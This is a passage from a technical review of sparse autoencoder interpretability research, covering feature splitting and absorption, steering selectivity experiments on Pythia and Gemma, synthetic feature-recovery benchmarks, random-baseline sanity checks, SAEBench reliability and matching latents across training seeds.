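Splitting is easier to handle than absorption. Another autoencoder had one latent for words starting with a capital L and one for words starting with a small l, which are easy to name and combine. Absorption leaves a latent with a sensible name but exceptions that are hard to predict. Chanin and colleagues warn that this makes latents unreliable detectors of behaviour such as deception. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, regardless of size or sparsity level. First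 letters are an unusually clean test case because every word has an exact label, but the argument from the sparsity penalty applies to any general concept with specific instances.

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues attribute both splitting and absorption to training that treats each input separately, without encouraging the autoencoder to use the same latent for the same concept across inputs. They add a term to the training objective that rewards this consistency.

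### Four labelled concepts in two language models

In a December 2025 paper, revised in 2026, Mueller and colleagues measured how far autoencoders achieve a one-to-one mapping. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is labeled passive, past, neutral and news. They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. In some training sets, they made positive sentiment more common in science sentences, with correlations of up to 1.

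They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained several types of autoencoder on the activations:

- ReLU autoencoders set negative values to 0 and penalise the total of the rest, as in the formula above.
- Top-K autoencoders keep only the most active latents for each input, here 128.
- SpADE activates a latent according to how close the input is to a learned point, which allows for concepts with more irregular shapes.
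- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the difference between the activations for two sentences.

They also included public autoencoders trained on ordinary text, and supervised linear probes for comparison.

The probes matched the labels best until the correlation between the two concepts reached 0.9. Top-K autoencoders and SSAEs generally came closest to the probes. This comparison used a version of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) that takes the best latent for each value of a concept and lets different values share a latent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that anyone who already knows which concepts to look for should use supervised methods.

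The DCI-ES scores showed more clearly what was wrong. All types of autoencoder scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. Most latents were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents.

To count how many latents are needed to detect a concept, Mueller and colleagues trained linear probes that could use only k latents and increased k until accuracy levelled off. This generally took about ten latents, even for concepts as simple as past tense. For ReLU autoencoders, accuracy was still rising between 10 and 50 latents. Probes on latents from Top-K autoencoders and SSAEs did better than probes on the same number of ordinary neurons, but probes on latents from ReLU autoencoders did not.

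The completeness score measures how a probe with access to every latent distributes importance among them, and the figure of ten latents was not calculated from it. The Top-K autoencoders for Pythia-70M had 128 active latents and left 97.6 per cent inactive, which suggests a total of about 5,000. With that many latents, a concept that depended equally on ten of them would have a completeness of 0.73, assuming the usual logarithm base. A score well below that means the full probe spread importance over more latents than it needed. Mueller and colleagues used impurity-based importances, which can have this effect when latents duplicate one another.

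The ReLU results are weak evidence about sparse codes in general, because these autoencoders were barely sparse. Between 41 and 50 per cent of their latents were active on a typical input, compared with less than 1 per cent in the public autoencoders. But splitting also occurred in the autoencoder types that were properly sparse, so a lack of sparsity does not account for it.

### Steering one latent at a time

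High disentanglement suggests that changing a latent should change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues found the latent that correlated best with each concept value, such as "past" or "science". They set each latent to five times its highest value in the training data, rebuilt the activations and let the model continue. They added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error so that only the change to the latent could affect the result. Probes on the model's final layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value had changed.

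Let Sᵢⱼ be the size of the change in value j when they steer the best latent for value i. The two scores for value i are

independenceᵢ = Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Sⱼᵢ and selectivityᵢ = Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ,

where the sums cover only the values of other concepts. Independence is high if other concepts' latents barely affect value i. Selectivity is high if value i's own latent barely affects other concepts. For example, if steering the latent for "past" changes "past" by 2, "passive" by 1, "science" by 0.5 and "positive" by 0.5, its selectivity is 2/2 = 1. The scores can exceed 1 because the intended effect isn't part of the denominator.

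The table gives the average for each autoencoder, with the highest score for any concept value in brackets. "Correlation" is the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training data.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
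| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The four concepts have eleven values in total, so each latent has seven to nine other values that it could disturb. A latent that moved everything equally would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14. All the averages are higher than that, and steering did raise the intended value. But a selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, or about half the intended effect for each of the other values. Even the best latent in the table, at 1.29, had side effects that totalled 78 per cent of its main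 effect. Stronger correlations in the training data had no consistent influence on selectivity, lowering it for the Top-K autoencoder on Pythia but raising it on Gemma.

Mueller and colleagues next steered two latents together. They call the latents disjoint if the joint effect is the sum of the separate ones. For example, if steering "science" raises the log-odds of "positive" by 0.8, and steering "positive" raises them by 2, steering both should raise them by 2.8. These sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder in the table.

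Additivity helps predict what a combination of changes will do, but it doesn't show that two latents control separate things. If every later layer computed only weighted sums, the effects of any two changes would add exactly, however many concepts each change affected.

### Why a good match did not give selective control

Steering latents that were informative about one concept affected several concepts. Mueller and colleagues had expected each latent to affect only its own concept, because disentanglement was high, but perhaps too weakly, because completeness was low and each latent held only part of the information about the concept.

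The disentanglement scores depend on when the encoder activates a latent. Steering adds the latent's decoder direction to the activations, and the effect depends on how later layers respond to that direction. With absorption, a latent can activate selectively and still have side effects when steered. The latent for "short", for example, is active only for that word, but its direction also contains "starts with S", so turning it up would strengthen both. Mueller and colleagues did not test whether absorption caused the side effects they found.

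Mueller and colleagues also tested another explanation. Dana Arad and others had found that the latents that best detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output, so Mueller's team repeated the experiment with latents chosen for their estimated influence on the final-layer probes. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. Choosing latents by influence favours large effects but doesn't screen out side effects.

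Some of the side effects may come from the strength of the steering, since five times a latent's maximum is far outside the range in which the researchers measured disentanglement. They tried weaker steering when testing whether effects add, but the table covers only the strongest setting. The table also doesn't compare these results with steering along a supervised probe's direction, so it's hard to tell how much of the problem comes from the autoencoders and how much from the language model, which might itself link science with positive sentiment.

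Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their grammar produces a much narrower range of text than autoencoders usually see, and that four concepts with a few fixed values each are a small sample. The comparison between types of autoencoder is also uneven, because the SSAEs used the models' final layer and the others used a middle layer. These limits matter for estimating how often side effects occur in practice, but they matter less for the narrower conclusion that high disentanglement does not guarantee selective steering, because a few clear counterexamples are enough to establish it.

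### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody has a list of the true features inside a real language model, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 features are active at a time, and some are much more common than others. Two-thirds of the features form trees in which a specific feature can occur only with its parent, as "golden retriever" can occur only with "dog". By construction, the data satisfy the assumption behind sparse autoencoders, so an autoencoder that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

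They trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each and treated each latent as a detector of the true feature that its direction matched best. The best type reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. Allowing more latents to be active made the detectors miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms.

Matching pursuit sparse autoencoders, which choose their latents one after another, gave the most accurate reconstructions, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features in fewer dimensions, the reconstructions improved and the match to the features got worse, apparently because the autoencoders used accidental overlaps between directions.

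Matryoshka autoencoders produced the best detectors. Their latents are arranged in nested groups of increasing size, and each group is trained to reconstruct the activations on its own. A general latent therefore has to work even when the more specific ones are unavailable, which should discourage absorption.

All these autoencoders had a quarter as many latents as there were features, which makes them more likely to mix features together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider having too few latents realistic, since autoencoders for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features.

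In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder as many latents as features and the correct level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, a Top-K autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other types recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In one of these, BatchTopK, only three features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

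When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but Top-K recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones, which explains how reconstruction can look so much better than recovery. By my calculation, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent. Top-K therefore missed most features but little of the activity, though someone searching for a rare behaviour may need one of the features it missed.

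The Matryoshka autoencoder was among the failures here, although it came first in SynthSAEBench. Its design suits features that form hierarchies, but Korznikov and colleagues used independent features. Their data also have one active feature for every 5 dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. These recovery rates therefore depend heavily on what researchers assume about the true features, and no one knows which assumptions fit a language model.

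### Random baselines and unreliable benchmarks

For real models, researchers judge autoencoders by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether autoencoders with partly random latents would also pass these tests. In one version they fixed every decoder direction at its random starting value, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

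The abstract compares the best of these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on three tests. On automated interpretability, which measures how well one language model can predict when a latent is active from another model's description of it, the baseline scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoders scored 0.90. On probing with a single latent, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively. On causal editing, in which a researcher changes, say, the country that a model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

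The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value. That is five times the similarity that let the "short" latent carry "starts with S". The strictly frozen versions are a better test, and their results were mixed. Fixed random directions in BatchTopK autoencoders scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, clearly below the 0.72 to 0.74 of trained ones. Only about 30 per cent of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7 when the encoder was random and fixed.

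The criticism is strongest for probing, where an autoencoder with fixed random directions scored 0.70 at one sparsity level, the same as the trained one. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, so finding one that predicts a concept is weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned it. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

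*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. Two of SAEBench's measures are meant to show whether a small group of latents controls one concept and no other. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as a profession, and compares the damage to that probe with the damage to probes for other classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on data in which two concepts always occur together, then removes the latents for the unwanted concept and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

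Chanin repeated each test with different random seeds on one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. The noise column gives the standard deviation between seeds as a percentage of the mean. For 35 autoencoders trained on the SynthSAEBench data, Chanin also compared the test scores with how well the latents matched the true features.

| Test | Latents used or removed | Noise | Rank correlation with true match |
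|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 1.2% | 0.70 |
| TPP | 500 | 2.8% | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | 6.2% | −0.64 |

The correlation for TPP was −0.03 with the usual ten latents. With 500, TPP looks better in the table, but its scores on real models fell during training, which would mean training makes an autoencoder worse. SCR had the same problem. Even with ten latents, a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests.

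The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. However, sparse probing is less useful for comparing autoencoders once accuracy nears 100 per cent. On the synthetic data, probes with 16 latents were more than 99 per cent accurate for almost every autoencoder, even though the average cosine similarity between latents and their matched features ranged only from 0.56 to 0.79 (1 would be perfect, and unrelated directions would give roughly 0.15). A concept can therefore be almost perfectly readable from a few latents even when none of them points in quite the right direction. Mueller and colleagues similarly found high informativeness without completeness.

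### When two latents are the same feature

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) compares autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30 per cent of their features. If sparse autoencoders found a model's true features, they should have learned the same ones each time.

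Any such figure depends on what counts as the same feature. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tests, each with its own similarity score, for whether two latents have the same decoder direction, are active on the same inputs, or change the model's output in the same way when removed. They prove that the first two tests can disagree completely, even when both autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents might have the same decoder direction but never be active together, for instance if one detected capital L and the other small l, or they might always be active together but have perpendicular decoder directions.

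The third test depends on both of the others. If the later layers computed only weighted sums, the similarity of two latents' effects would be

(similarity of activity) × (cosine between the directions' effects on the output).

It could therefore never exceed the similarity of their activity. The capital and small L latents would score 0, even though each has the same effect on the output when it is active.

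Since a latent may correspond to parts of several others, Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no match with partial matches. They weight each latent by its share of its autoencoder's total average squared activity. They then distribute the weights of one autoencoder's latents over those of the other so as to minimize a total penalty, which is larger when weight moves between latents that are active on different inputs. This is a version of the optimal transport problem.

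In an idealised split, one latent becomes several that are active on separate sets of inputs, and each new latent receives its share of the old one's squared activity. With two equal halves, each gets 50 per cent and has an activity similarity of √0.5, or 0.71, with the original. A rule that accepted only pairs above 0.8 would match neither half to the original, although together they reproduce it exactly. In an idealised case of absorption, most of the general latent's weight goes to its counterpart and the absorbed part goes to the specific latent. That part would be a fifth with the proportions in Chanin and colleagues' four-feature example.

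Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to pairs of small autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Two latents from different autoencoders both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my", so someone comparing their top words would probably name them the same. In texts about families, 98.75 per cent of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second latent's weight. The second latent therefore contained almost all of the first, along with a good deal more.

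These shares also depend on the texts and on a smoothing setting in the calculation. They reflect only when latents are active, so even a share of 100 per cent in both directions would not prove that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model's output.
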